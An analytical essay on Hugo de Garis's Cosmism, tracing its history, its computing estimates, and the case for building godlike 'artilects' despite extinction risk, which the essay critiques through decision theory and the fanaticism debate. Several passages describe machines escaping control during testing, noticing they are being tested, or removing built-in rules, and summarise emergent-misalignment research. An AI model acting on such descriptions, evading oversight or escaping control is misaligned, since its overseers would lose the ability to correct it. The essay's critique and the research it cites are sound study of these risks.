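# Hugo de Garis's Cosmism: the case for building godlike machines at the risk of human extinction

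## Hugo de Garis and the meaning of Cosmism

Cosmism is the artificial intelligence researcher Hugo de Garis's name for the view that humanity should build machines vastly more intelligent than itself, even though those machines might exterminate it. De Garis developed the idea in articles, lectures and a book from 1989 onwards. He predicted that Cosmism would become a mass ideology, that a rival ideology would form to defend the human species, and that a war between the two sides late in the twenty-first century would kill billions of people. He considered himself a Cosmist, with some reservations.

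De Garis warns about people who see the danger of advanced AI clearly and build it anyway, whereas many other warnings concern accidents or builders who don't understand what they are building.

### The author

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) says he took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, avoided conscription for the Vietnam War and left Australia at 23. He tutored mathematics in Cambridge, worked in the computer industry in Brussels, and went back to university at 40. The Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, dates his Brussels doctorate in artificial intelligence and artificial life to 1991.

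He specialised in evolving neural networks, which are circuits loosely modelled on brain cells. He generated many networks at random, kept the ones that performed best, altered them slightly and repeated the cycle. From 1993 he tried to assemble "artificial brains" from such networks at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto. He continued the work at the Starlab laboratory in Brussels from 2000, at Utah State University from 2001 and later at universities in Wuhan and Xiamen. He retired in 2010. The interviewer Nikola Danaylov reported in *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012) that de Garis then began studying graduate-level mathematics and physics and posting his lectures online.

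### The vocabulary

De Garis coined words on purpose. In the 1980s he used a set of invented terms to campaign for men's liberation in the European media, and he writes that the experience taught him he could push a new ideology to the press.

De Garis's central term is "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He uses it for machines of "godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level", but he also calls the talking household robots of the next few decades "early artilects". Only the first sense matters for Cosmism, because household robots would not provoke a war.

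In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in 1989, de Garis (1990) accepted that engineers would build machines that were both intelligent and obedient, but he denied that these would be artilects. An artilect redesigns itself, and so "by definition, is beyond our control". In these terms, someone who proposes to build a superhuman machine and keep it under control is not proposing to build an artilect, and that person has no obvious place in either of the two main camps in de Garis's scheme.

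Those two camps are the Cosmists, who favour building artilects, and the Terrans, who oppose it because they put human survival first. De Garis derives "Cosmist" from "cosmos" and "Terran" from *terra*, the Latin for earth. He concedes that the labels are loaded, since "Cosmist" suggests a broad view and "Terran" an inward-looking one, and explains that he chose them as a Cosmist himself: "There is power in labels." Terrans don't necessarily object to clever machines, but they want to ban those above a certain level of intelligence.

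De Garis's 2008 paper *The Artilect War* describes a third group, the Cyborgs, who "want to become artilects themselves by adding artilectual components to their own ...". He had earlier described them as either a separate category or a subgroup of the Cosmists, and he doubts that they offer a way to avoid the conflict. He estimates that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. Terrans would therefore see a person with a grain of matter engineered to use that capacity in their head as an artilect with a human face.

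De Garis calls the whole controversy "species dominance" and asks, "Who or what should be dominant species, artilects or human beings?" He expects this question to divide the twenty-first century as the question of who should own capital divided the twentieth. He distinguishes two wars it could lead to. The artilect war would be fought among humans, Cosmists against Terrans, over whether to build the machines. The Terrans would fight it to prevent a "species dominance war" between humans and artilects that already exist, which de Garis gives humans no chance of winning.

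De Garis's Cosmism shares its name with Russian Cosmism, an older and separate tradition that goes back to the nineteenth-century thinker Nikolai Fedorov. *Transcendence, Life Against Death, and Scientifically Inspired Visions for the Future* (Wallach, 2015) describes the Russian tradition as one man's attempt to reconcile spiritual dreams of transcendence with scientific hopes for a better life. Fedorov wanted humanity to conquer death and raise its ancestors, which is close to the opposite of accepting a risk of human extinction. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses the name for a third doctrine, the subject of *What Is Cosmism?* (2010).

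### What a Cosmist accepts

De Garis states the doctrine most exactly in the 2001 manuscript. A Cosmist, he writes, "by definition, is someone in favor of building artilects". He argues that artilects, once they exist, may find humans so inferior and such a nuisance that they decide to wipe them out, so a Cosmist "is prepared to accept the risk that the human species is wiped out". Extinction, he adds, would mean the death of the reader's grandchildren and his own, and would be "the worst calamity in human history".

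The definition of a Cosmist does not require wanting extinction. A Cosmist can regard the end of humanity as a horror, think it fairly unlikely, and still vote to build godlike machines, just as a driver accepts some risk of a crash without hoping for one. De Garis goes further when he describes how Cosmists will think. He writes that the survival of one species on one minor planet will be a matter of "miniscule importance" to them. This describes a committed Cosmist and is much stronger than the definition. De Garis himself meets the definition but doesn't fit this description very well, since he reports nightmares about the deaths of his own descendants.

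The move from the definition's second step to its third is weak. An enthusiast who is convinced that artilects would treat their makers kindly, and so wants them built, counts as a Cosmist under the manuscript's glossary but has not knowingly accepted the risk of extinction. De Garis replies that nobody could be certain of such kindness, so whoever decides to build artilects has decided to run the risk. That may be true of the act, but it does not show that the enthusiast understood the risk, which matters if the question is how many people would knowingly take it. De Garis closed this gap when he asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might wipe humanity out. A Cosmist in the full sense wants artilects built and knowingly accepts that risk.

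A second difficulty is that the definition gives no figure for the risk. As de Garis tells it, Terrans argue that the risk must be zero, and that the only way to keep it there is never to build artilects. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore a Cosmist, as is someone who would accept even odds. De Garis partly admits the problem, writing that he paints the division in "very stark, black and white terms, for dramatic effect", and that people's real sympathies will range across every mixture of the two. But he insists that the decision itself is binary, because in the end humanity either builds artilects or does not. His scheme leaves little room for building them later if somebody can show that the danger has become small, though many cautious people would probably give that answer first.

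### How the doctrine took shape

*What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), the earliest of the main texts, appeared in *AI Magazine* in June 1989. In it, de Garis forecast that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. The abstract already contains the word "artilect", the question of which species is to be dominant, and a plea for a world conference on the subject, but it does not contain the words "Cosmist" or "Terran".

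The word "Cosmist" appears in an essay that de Garis wrote in May 1989 and the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published in 1990. Writing for philosophers, he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom might lead. He imagined a worldwide ban on artilects, then asked whether it should last for ever or whether humanity might have a "moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution". He called people who believed in such a duty "Cosmists". At this stage he called their opponents "Terras" or "Terrestrialists", and used "Terran" only as an adjective.

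The reason for the name "Cosmist" also changed. In the 1989 essay, it refers to where the machines would go, since artilects would probably not stay on a provincial little planet when they had a trillion trillion stars to choose from. By 2001, it refers to the "cosmic" perspective of the people who build them.

The noun "Terran" was in use by 28 August 1997, when the programmer Hal Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised for a mailing list an interview that de Garis had given to *Wired*. Finney used both "Cosmist" and "Terran", though he found the terminology confusing. In the 1989 essay de Garis had suggested sending willing Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there and bear the consequences, as a possible way out of the dilemma. In Finney's summary, by contrast, the Cosmists flee into space and the Terrans pursue them to destroy them. An undated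 text from de Garis's Kyoto years, which Eugene Leitl forwarded to a mailing list, contains the declaration "I'm a Cosmist" and the prediction that "this new Cosmist doctrine" would dominate the politics of the coming century.

In February 2001 de Garis set out the two camps and the likely war in a short essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* His full-length argument is in a book manuscript dated the same year and marked "Second Version". The manuscript adds to the philosophy essay an open declaration of allegiance, a chapter of systematic argument for each side, Cosmist and Terran, a developed account of the war, and a glossary of the new terms. ETC Publications published the book in 2005 as *The Artilect War: Cosmists vs. Terrans*. Quotations from the book here and below come from the 2001 manuscript, and the printed wording may differ.

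In March 2008 de Garis presented a condensed version in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the project of building machines with broad, humanlike competence. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008) is an eleven-page paper that refers readers to the book for detail. It gives the Cyborgs, whom the manuscript's introduction had mentioned "in passing", their own section of arguments, and it divides humanity into three camps instead of the manuscript's two. De Garis also asks philosophers to found a branch of applied ethics for artilects, as he had in similar terms nineteen years earlier.

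### Six arguments for building artilects

De Garis gives six arguments in the manuscript's Cosmist chapter and says he put the most powerful first. He kept the same six in the same order in 2008.

1. The "big picture" argument: a human life of some eighty years, on a planet circling one of about 200 billion stars in one galaxy among billions, is negligible on the cosmic scale, whereas immortal artilects could explore and understand that larger world.
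2. The "scientific religion" argument: Cosmism could satisfy the religious longings of people whose knowledge of science prevents them from believing in souls, miracles or an afterlife.
3. The "building artilect gods" argument: the powers of an artilect the size of an asteroid would be so great that the prospect of creating one would attract Cosmists more strongly than the danger repelled them.
4. The "human striving" argument: evolution has made humans curious and restless, so they will build artilects for the reason they climb mountains, all the more so once general affluence has left them bored.
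5. The "economic momentum" argument: conversational computers, household robots and teaching machines will become the foundation of the world economy, and an industry that supports millions of livelihoods will be very hard to stop.
6. The "military momentum" argument: rival powers, chiefly the United States and China, will not dare to fall behind in intelligent weapons, so governments will shelter artilect research even from a hostile majority of their own citizens.

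Some of these arguments, including the economic and military ones, are forecasts. De Garis calls those two "passive", meaning that they would take effect almost by default, regardless of how hard Cosmist intellectuals pressed them. If they are correct, people will probably build artilects, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome it. Much of the striving argument is also a forecast, since in it de Garis asks whether humans will be able to stop themselves.

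A Terran could accept everything de Garis says about markets and armies and conclude only that the ban has to come early. The case for preferring a world with artilects, despite the risk to everyone alive, therefore rests mainly on the first three arguments. The second and third are hard to tell apart because he describes the appeal of both as religious.

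## How artilects would be built and why nobody could guarantee their behaviour

The arguments for welcoming artilects rest on the assumption that engineers could build them. De Garis supports this assumption by multiplying a few numbers to estimate how much computing a lump of matter can do.

### The capacity calculation

De Garis compares brains and machines by how many bits (0s or 1s) they process each second. In the 2008 version, he says the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to roughly 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. The total is therefore at most about 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

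De Garis bases his estimate for the machine on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extended the trend to about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit. A handheld object contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms, so it would hold 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the device makes 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ switches a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. He puts an asteroid-sized machine at 10⁵² switches a second, or 10³⁶ times the rate of the brain. He doesn't show his working for the asteroid, but at the same switching speed it would need 10³⁷ atoms, about the number in a ball of silicon 700 metres across.

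In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis describes a bigger machine, with 10⁴⁰ or even 10⁵⁰ atoms, and calculates that it would perform 10⁵⁵ or 10⁶⁵ switches a second. He says this is 10⁴⁰ or 10⁵⁰ times the brain's rate, although his own figures make it 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁹. More seriously, he proposes to take the material from the asteroid belt, but 10⁵⁰ atoms is nearly as many as the whole Earth contains and about two thousand times as many as the belt does.

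These slips hardly affect the conclusion. If the brain did a million times more processing than de Garis allows, the handheld device would still be ahead by a factor of 10¹⁷. His use of Moore's law is a bigger problem. The law describes the number of components on the surface of a chip, and a layer of atoms one centimetre square contains only about 10¹⁵ atoms. To reach 10²⁴ bits at one bit per atom, engineers would have to stack a billion layers, and a solid block of circuitry would be hard to cool.

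De Garis also suspected that his numbers were far too small, because artilects would be quantum computers. A quantum computer with N bits can hold a blend of all 2ᴺ possible settings of its bits, and de Garis reasoned that it can "compute 2ᴺ things at a time". But measuring the result gives only one string of N bits. Programmers have to arrange the calculation so that wrong answers cancel out, and they know how to get an exponential speedup this way for only a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers. So 2ᴺ doesn't measure what such a machine could do in general.

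### The heat problem

In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A handheld artilect that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off at least 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An asteroid-sized artilect, at 10⁵² erasures a second, would need the output of about 75,000 suns.

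De Garis writes that conventional circuits packed at molecular density would melt and even explode. His plan for building artilects therefore depends on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

An ordinary AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a computer, takes in two bits and outputs a single bit, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and each set of outputs comes from only one set of inputs. Fredkin gates, which have three inputs and three outputs, are enough to build any computer circuit. A reversible machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to where it began. The only information it needs to erase is the copy, once nobody needs it.

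De Garis calls such a machine "heatless", but in real circuits the heat approaches zero only as the switching slows down. Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of the British reversible-chip company Vaire, explains in FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work for half the power. This saving depends on slower switching, whereas de Garis needs his atoms to switch in a femtosecond.

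His own design would have to lose almost no energy. An unexcited atom stands for 0 and an excited one for 1, and exciting an atom typically takes an electronvolt (about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) or more. At 10⁴⁰ switches a second, roughly 10²¹ watts would flow in and out of a device the size of an apple. To run on a kilowatt, like a small electric heater, the device could lose only about one part in 10¹⁸ of that energy.

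Present chips are nowhere near this. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that it ran at 500 megahertz, two million times slower than one switch per femtosecond. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company kept the logic on its first chip simple, using adders and shift registers, because it had put more effort into the resonator that recycles the energy. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the early silicon as proof of concept. Still, Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years.

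The technology is worth pursuing for ordinary computers. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes it as the way for supercomputers to keep improving once conventional efficiency gains slow down. But a saving of a third, or even of nine tenths, would not bring a handheld artilect any closer.

Machines could still surpass brains without reversible computing. A device that used 20 watts, about as much as a brain, and erased bits at Landauer's minimum energy could erase 7 × 10²¹ of them a second, some 700,000 times de Garis's figure for the brain. Today's chips use many thousands of times more energy per operation than that minimum, so engineers are far from reaching even this point. Exceeding the human level by a factor of "trillions of trillions" would require nearly perfect reversible computing.

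### From processing speed to intelligence

In 2008 de Garis wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate of 10¹⁶ bits a second but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". So by his own account, matching that rate is not enough to produce a mind.

Some colleagues had accused de Garis of overlooking this objection, which he associates with the physicist Roger Penrose. In the manuscript he says he is open to it, but that it doesn't change his basic thesis. He argues that evolution assembled molecules into intelligent, conscious beings, so it can be done, and science can copy the method. Molecular robots would explore the brain from inside. Neuroscientists would learn how its circuits think, and brain builders would put the same principles into machines. In time a general "intelligence theory" would explain why Einstein's brain was so much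 cleverer than most and how to go beyond it.

This is a good argument that human-level machines are possible, but it offers little support for claims about more intelligent ones. De Garis assumes that intelligence is correlated with processing rate, and concludes that an artilect could be trillions of trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. No accepted scale of intelligence gives that number a meaning. Extra speed also helps much less with some problems than with others. If a computer has to check every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the work, so a machine 10³⁶ times faster could handle only about 120 more choices in the same time.

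Two of his other estimates are easier to interpret. In one, he assumes that simulating a neuron takes a trillion bits and that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, so an asteroid storing 10⁴⁰ bits could hold 10¹⁸ simulated brains. This estimate concerns the number of minds, not their quality. In the other, he notes that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons, so a machine with only human-level intelligence could do the work of a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds, at least in a subject that needs no experiments. Either result would change the world without requiring an intelligence that humans couldn't recognise.

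### Evolution in place of design

An engineer who knew the principles of the brain would still have to connect a quadrillion synapses in the right way. De Garis thought that nobody could design such a network, and that the only practical method was the cycle of mutation, testing and selection he used to evolve his own neural networks. He called this evolutionary engineering.

De Garis illustrates the method with his doctoral work. He connected 16 artificial neurons to one another and to themselves, making 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described the whole network. The procedure starts with about a hundred random strings. Each resulting network controls a pair of stick legs on a computer screen, and the program measures how far the legs walk. The program then makes "children" from the best strings by flipping an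 occasional digit or swapping sections between two strings. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walk well. De Garis later evolved a separate network for each behaviour of Lizzy, a simulated four-legged creature, and could make it change smoothly from walking straight to turning.

The engineer never needs to know why a network produces walking. De Garis calls this "complexity independence". Selection depends only on the score, so the resulting circuit can be more complicated than anything a person could have designed. He considers this the great strength of evolutionary engineering, and expects the Terrans to use it as an argument against him.

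### The argument from unpredictable complexity

The Terrans argue that artilects could be built only by evolving them, and that an evolved artilect would be too complex for anyone to work out its behaviour from its structure. Engineers could take apart a single evolved circuit to see how it worked, but that would not tell them how to produce a desired behaviour in the next one. As de Garis puts it, "Analysis is possible, prediction is difficult." Since nobody could calculate the risk that artilects would turn on humans, the Terrans conclude that humanity should not take it.

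One of his correspondents suggested writing "respect for humanity" into the machines' basic software, much as the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots laws against harming people. De Garis had thought Asimov's idea naive since his teens. To put such a rule into a brain, engineers would need to understand the brain far better than they do. Later mutations could alter the circuits that carried the rule, and a clever enough artilect could remove it.

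Cosmists might propose to test each machine in the factory. The Terrans would answer that the test could be fatal, since a machine near human-level intelligence might suddenly improve itself and escape control while the engineers were examining it. De Garis says the Cosmists will find the whole argument "very difficult" to refute, and he doesn't offer a refutation, though he is a Cosmist himself.

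People predict the behaviour of many things whose inner workings they don't understand. Farmers bred placid cattle long before anyone knew about genes, by selecting for temperament as well as size. An evolutionary engineer could likewise score networks for harmlessness as well as skill, and stop the mutations once a circuit was good enough. But selection acts only on behaviour that appears in the tests. A calf grows up in much the same world as its parents, whereas an artilect far more capable than its testers would have options that no test had covered, and it might notice that it was being tested. A record of good behaviour would still be evidence, but it would be least reliable in situations where the machine had the most power.

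If nobody can work out an artilect's attitudes from its structure, nobody can conclude from that structure that it will probably be murderous. The argument from unpredictability therefore shows only that the risk may not be zero, and the Terrans also need their premise that only zero risk is acceptable. The argument has more force against a cautious Cosmist, who would build artilects only if somebody could show that the danger was small, because nobody could show that with de Garis's methods.

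### Trained networks

Engineers train today's leading AI systems by gradient descent rather than by mutation and selection. Gradient descent calculates, for every connection in a neural network, which small change would improve the network's score, and then makes all the changes together. This is far more efficient than waiting for useful random mutations, but it shares the property that worries the Terrans. Engineers choose the score and the training material, but nobody writes the billions of connection strengths that result, and nobody can tell from them what the network will do.

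De Garis expected the analysis of evolved circuits to be tedious and not very useful. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have had better results than he expected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it chose possible rhyme words before it began a line, and that they could change the line by suppressing the chosen word. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

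Two other experiments bear on the difference between analysis and prediction. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a language model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained no such ideas. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the internal activity of models before and after such training. They found a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that strongly controlled the effect, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave.

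So analysis after the event did make some prediction possible, which is more than de Garis allowed, but it fell far short of a guarantee. The second team knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for because the first had already found it by chance. A weaker form of de Garis's argument applies to trained networks. Engineers can learn a good deal about why a network behaves as it does, but they can't yet rule out behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

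### The forecasts and what happened

De Garis attached dates to many of his predictions, mostly in the 2001 manuscript.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One bit per atom by about 2020, and 10²⁴ bits in a handheld object | IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in a laboratory in 2017. The largest solid-state drives announced in 2025 hold about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 500 million times short. |
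| Molecular robots that build things atom by atom, by 2020–2030 | Nobody has built a general-purpose one. |
| A trillion-dollar industry in brain-based computers by 2020 | The great AI boom began after 2022, and its machines use conventional chips. |
| Conversation machines that begin as toys and improve until the public grows uneasy | Broadly correct, although the machines arrived as software and not as household robots. |
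| No "interestingly" intelligent artilects before 2030, and none at the human level for decades | Much too late for many kinds of intellectual work. AI systems hold fluent conversations, complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. |

De Garis expected the hardware too early and the abilities too late because of the order in which he thought things would happen. He believed that nanotechnology had to come first, because only molecular tools could reveal how the brain works, and that machines could become intelligent only after that. In the manuscript's chapter of questions, he guessed that it would take at least 50 years "to even begin to make real achievements" in artificial brains. AI researchers instead skipped nanotechnology and the study of the brain it was meant to allow, and trained large networks on enormous quantities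 of text. They found that ability grew with computing power, so his emphasis on hardware was partly right, but they needed far less of it than he supposed. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion connection strengths, roughly a thousandth of the number of synapses he estimated the brain has.

The second error matters more for Cosmism. De Garis uses the term "climbing time" for the years between the first signs of machine intelligence and the start of its explosive rise. He thought that if this period lasted less than about five years, people would not have time to divide into Cosmists and Terrans, so there would be no artilect war, though humans might still have to fight the artilects. He expected it to last at least ten years, and probably decades, because copying the brain would be slow.

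That reason no longer holds, because AI has advanced without anyone having to copy the brain. If the climb began with the chatbots of 2022, it has already lasted four years. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, and researchers disagree about how close an explosive rise might be. A short climb would make de Garis's warning about artilects more urgent, but it would also make the mass Cosmist movement he predicted less likely.

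## Why Cosmists rank one artilect above the human species

De Garis ends his chapter on technology by saying that "Can does not imply ought". He argues that people ought to build artilects mainly because he thinks a single one would matter so much more than all of humanity that never building one would be worse than human extinction.

In 1989 de Garis only asked whether it might be a "crime" on a cosmic scale for humanity to have the power to start the next phase of evolution and not use it. By February 2001 he had made up his mind. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he wrote that the end of the human species would be a smaller tragedy, for him, than not seeing the birth of the artilects. He conceded that this sounds monstrous and is monstrous "in human terms."

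### The argument in steps

De Garis doesn't set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Human life is negligible on the cosmic scale.
2. An artilect, which would be immortal and able to explore the universe, would not be negligible. One artilect would be worth a trillion trillion people (10²⁴), according to the 2001 manuscript, or a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶), according to the February 2001 essay.
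3. The universe would therefore lose far more if humanity never built artilects than if humanity died out. Never building them would be a "cosmic tragedy".
4. So humanity should build artilects, even though they might exterminate it.

The claim that human life is negligible comes from de Garis's "big picture" argument that people are "of zero significance on the cosmic scale". He also thinks it almost certain that countless other species have already built artilects and been superseded by them. That would answer the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen aliens if they exist. De Garis suggests that artilects billions of years old would find humans about as interesting as moss.

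De Garis puts "worth" in quotation marks and never explains where his two ratios of artilect to human worth come from. They match his estimates of how many times faster than the brain a handheld artilect and an asteroid-sized one would be.

De Garis also compares the artilect with a human lifetime. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain that processes 10¹⁶ bits a second processes roughly 10²⁵ bits in a lifetime. An artilect of 10⁴⁰ atoms would process 10⁵⁵ bits in one second, the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives. He then supposes that ten billion people take ten years to double what humanity knows. Their brains would process about 10³⁵ bits in that time, and the artilect could process 10²⁰ times as many every second. These calculations compare amounts of processing, and de Garis gives no reason why more processing means greater worth.

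### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis tells a story to explain why he is a Cosmist at heart. A visitor with godlike technology comes to Earth three billion years ago, when the only life is single-celled bacteria. The visitor alters the DNA of every bacterium so that its descendants can never evolve into many-celled creatures. Plants, animals and people will therefore never exist, and nobody will write Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. He notes that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", since those creatures ate them in enormous numbers.

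De Garis then puts humans in the position of the bacteria. He asks what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth Symphony will be if they kill billions of people, and answers that people are too stupid to know, just as a mouse could not study general relativity.

Most readers will agree that the visitor did something terrible, but they can agree without becoming Cosmists, because they know and love what the visitor prevented. A reader who mourns the Ninth Symphony uses human taste to judge a world without humans, and de Garis says that taste could not recognise what artilects would produce. The story therefore gives no reason to expect that artilects' achievements would be good by any standard a person could hold.

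The bacteria also survived the arrival of larger creatures, which ate some of them and gave the rest new places to live. The Earth still has something like 10³⁰ bacteria. The story supports letting new kinds of life arise alongside the old. It would resemble the choice de Garis describes only if animals had exterminated the bacteria, and even then the comparison would be imperfect, because bacteria, unlike humans, have no plans, fears or children they love.

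The visitor also permanently sabotages a process that was already under way, whereas people who decline to build a machine sabotage nothing, and their grandchildren can reverse the decision. De Garis blurs this difference when he writes that Cosmists will regard Terrans as "deicidal monsters", or killers of gods. If nobody builds an artilect, no artilect has lost anything, but extermination would kill people who exist. Many philosophers think that a universe with more good lives in it is better, but objecting to Terrans on that ground is a weaker complaint than accusing them of murder.

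### What the exchange rate would justify

Taken literally, the exchange rate has consequences that de Garis doesn't work out. People usually compare risky options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that an attempt to build an artilect is certain to kill all 8 billion people alive, and has a probability *p* of producing one artilect worth 10²⁴ people. The attempt has an expected value of *p* × 10²⁴ lives, while leaving things alone has a value of 8 × 10⁹. The attempt therefore has the higher expected value whenever *p* is greater than 8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁴, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

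That is one chance in 125 trillion. A person who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries that require picking six numbers out of 49 has a slightly worse chance of winning both jackpots.

It may seem unfair to count only people now alive, since extinction would also prevent future generations. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people at a time living for 80 years each, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Including them makes little difference:

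| Worth of one artilect | Lives lost | Chance of success that would justify certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ people | 8 billion alive now | 1 in 125 trillion |
| 10²⁴ people | 10¹⁴ over a million years | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10³⁶ people | 8 billion alive now | 1 in 125 trillion trillion |
| 10³⁶ people | 10¹⁴ over a million years | 1 in 10 billion trillion |

By definition, a Cosmist only has to accept a risk of extinction. At these rates, a Cosmist should also accept certain extinction in exchange for a tiny chance of building an artilect. Safety measures would hardly ever be worthwhile. If a precaution were certain to save everyone alive but reduced the chance of getting an artilect from 50 per cent to 49.9999999999 per cent, the Cosmist should refuse it, because the reduction would be equivalent to losing a trillion lives, 125 times the number saved.

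### Fanaticism

Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability, however small, there is some larger benefit for which that probability of getting it is better than the certain benefit.

Wilkinson's main example is close to Cosmism. In it, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will spend it on bednets and certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The other is researching how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, your donation might lead to an infinite number of blissful lives running on positronium computers. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, but if you fund it, one person will die of malaria,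 almost certainly for nothing.

Many philosophers consider this absurd and have tried to avoid it. Wilkinson lists two common approaches. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, like some eighteenth-century students of probability, propose ignoring outcomes that are unlikely enough. Others, including many economists, limit how much any outcome can count. The few who accept fanatical conclusions include Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek.

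Wilkinson agrees with them and argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance.

A better argument is that it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something equally strange. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

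Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risk goes wrong somewhere in such a series. Under a "reckless" theory, people should accept every exchange. Under a "timid" theory, people may sometimes refuse an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Timid theories also have odd implications. If the total value of all lives has a ceiling, each new happy life adds less as the total approaches it, so whether a gamble is worth taking could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021) examined two arguments of this kind in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* later defended one of them against Russell's objections. Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, which *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls "permissivism".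 On this view, a person's preferences can have gaps that make them neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

De Garis's two camps fit this scheme closely. A Cosmist who takes the exchange rate literally is reckless, and the Terrans are timid because they would give up any benefit to keep the risk of extinction at exactly zero. Neither camp weighs a serious chance of disaster against a serious chance of benefit, as most people who think about building powerful machines would want to do.

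De Garis could reply that he isn't gambling on long odds, because he thinks humanity will probably be able to build artilects. That is a fair reply about the engineering, but the exchange rate could also be wrong. A sceptic might give one chance in a billion to the claim that an artilect is worth 10²⁴ people. The artilect's expected value would still be 10¹⁵ people, or 125,000 times the population of the world. By this reasoning, even someone who is almost sure that Cosmism is false ought to act as a Cosmist. Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem in general: if people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, anyone who gives a reckless theory any credence at all must act recklessly.

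The same multiplication also counts against Cosmism, because a mind capable of 10²⁴ times as much good experience as a person might be capable of 10²⁴ times as much suffering. The case for building an artilect then depends on how much more likely it is to be blissful than wretched. If the two probabilities differ by less than 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, humanity's survival outweighs the difference. Nobody could estimate them that precisely, least of all for machines whose behaviour de Garis considers unpredictable.

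The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would stop calculating at this point. His *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can set such methods aside without being irrational when the values are huge and the results are bad. That advice is reasonable, but it leaves unclear when to stop. Cosmists' critics have less need to settle that question, because de Garis gives so little support for the enormous number that causes the problem.

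### Small in a large universe

De Garis asks whether human extinction would matter from the galaxy's point of view, and answers that "the universe wouldn't give a damn". This is true, but the universe wouldn't care whether artilects existed either. If its indifference makes human extinction unimportant, it makes the failure to build artilects unimportant too, and neither can be a cosmic tragedy.

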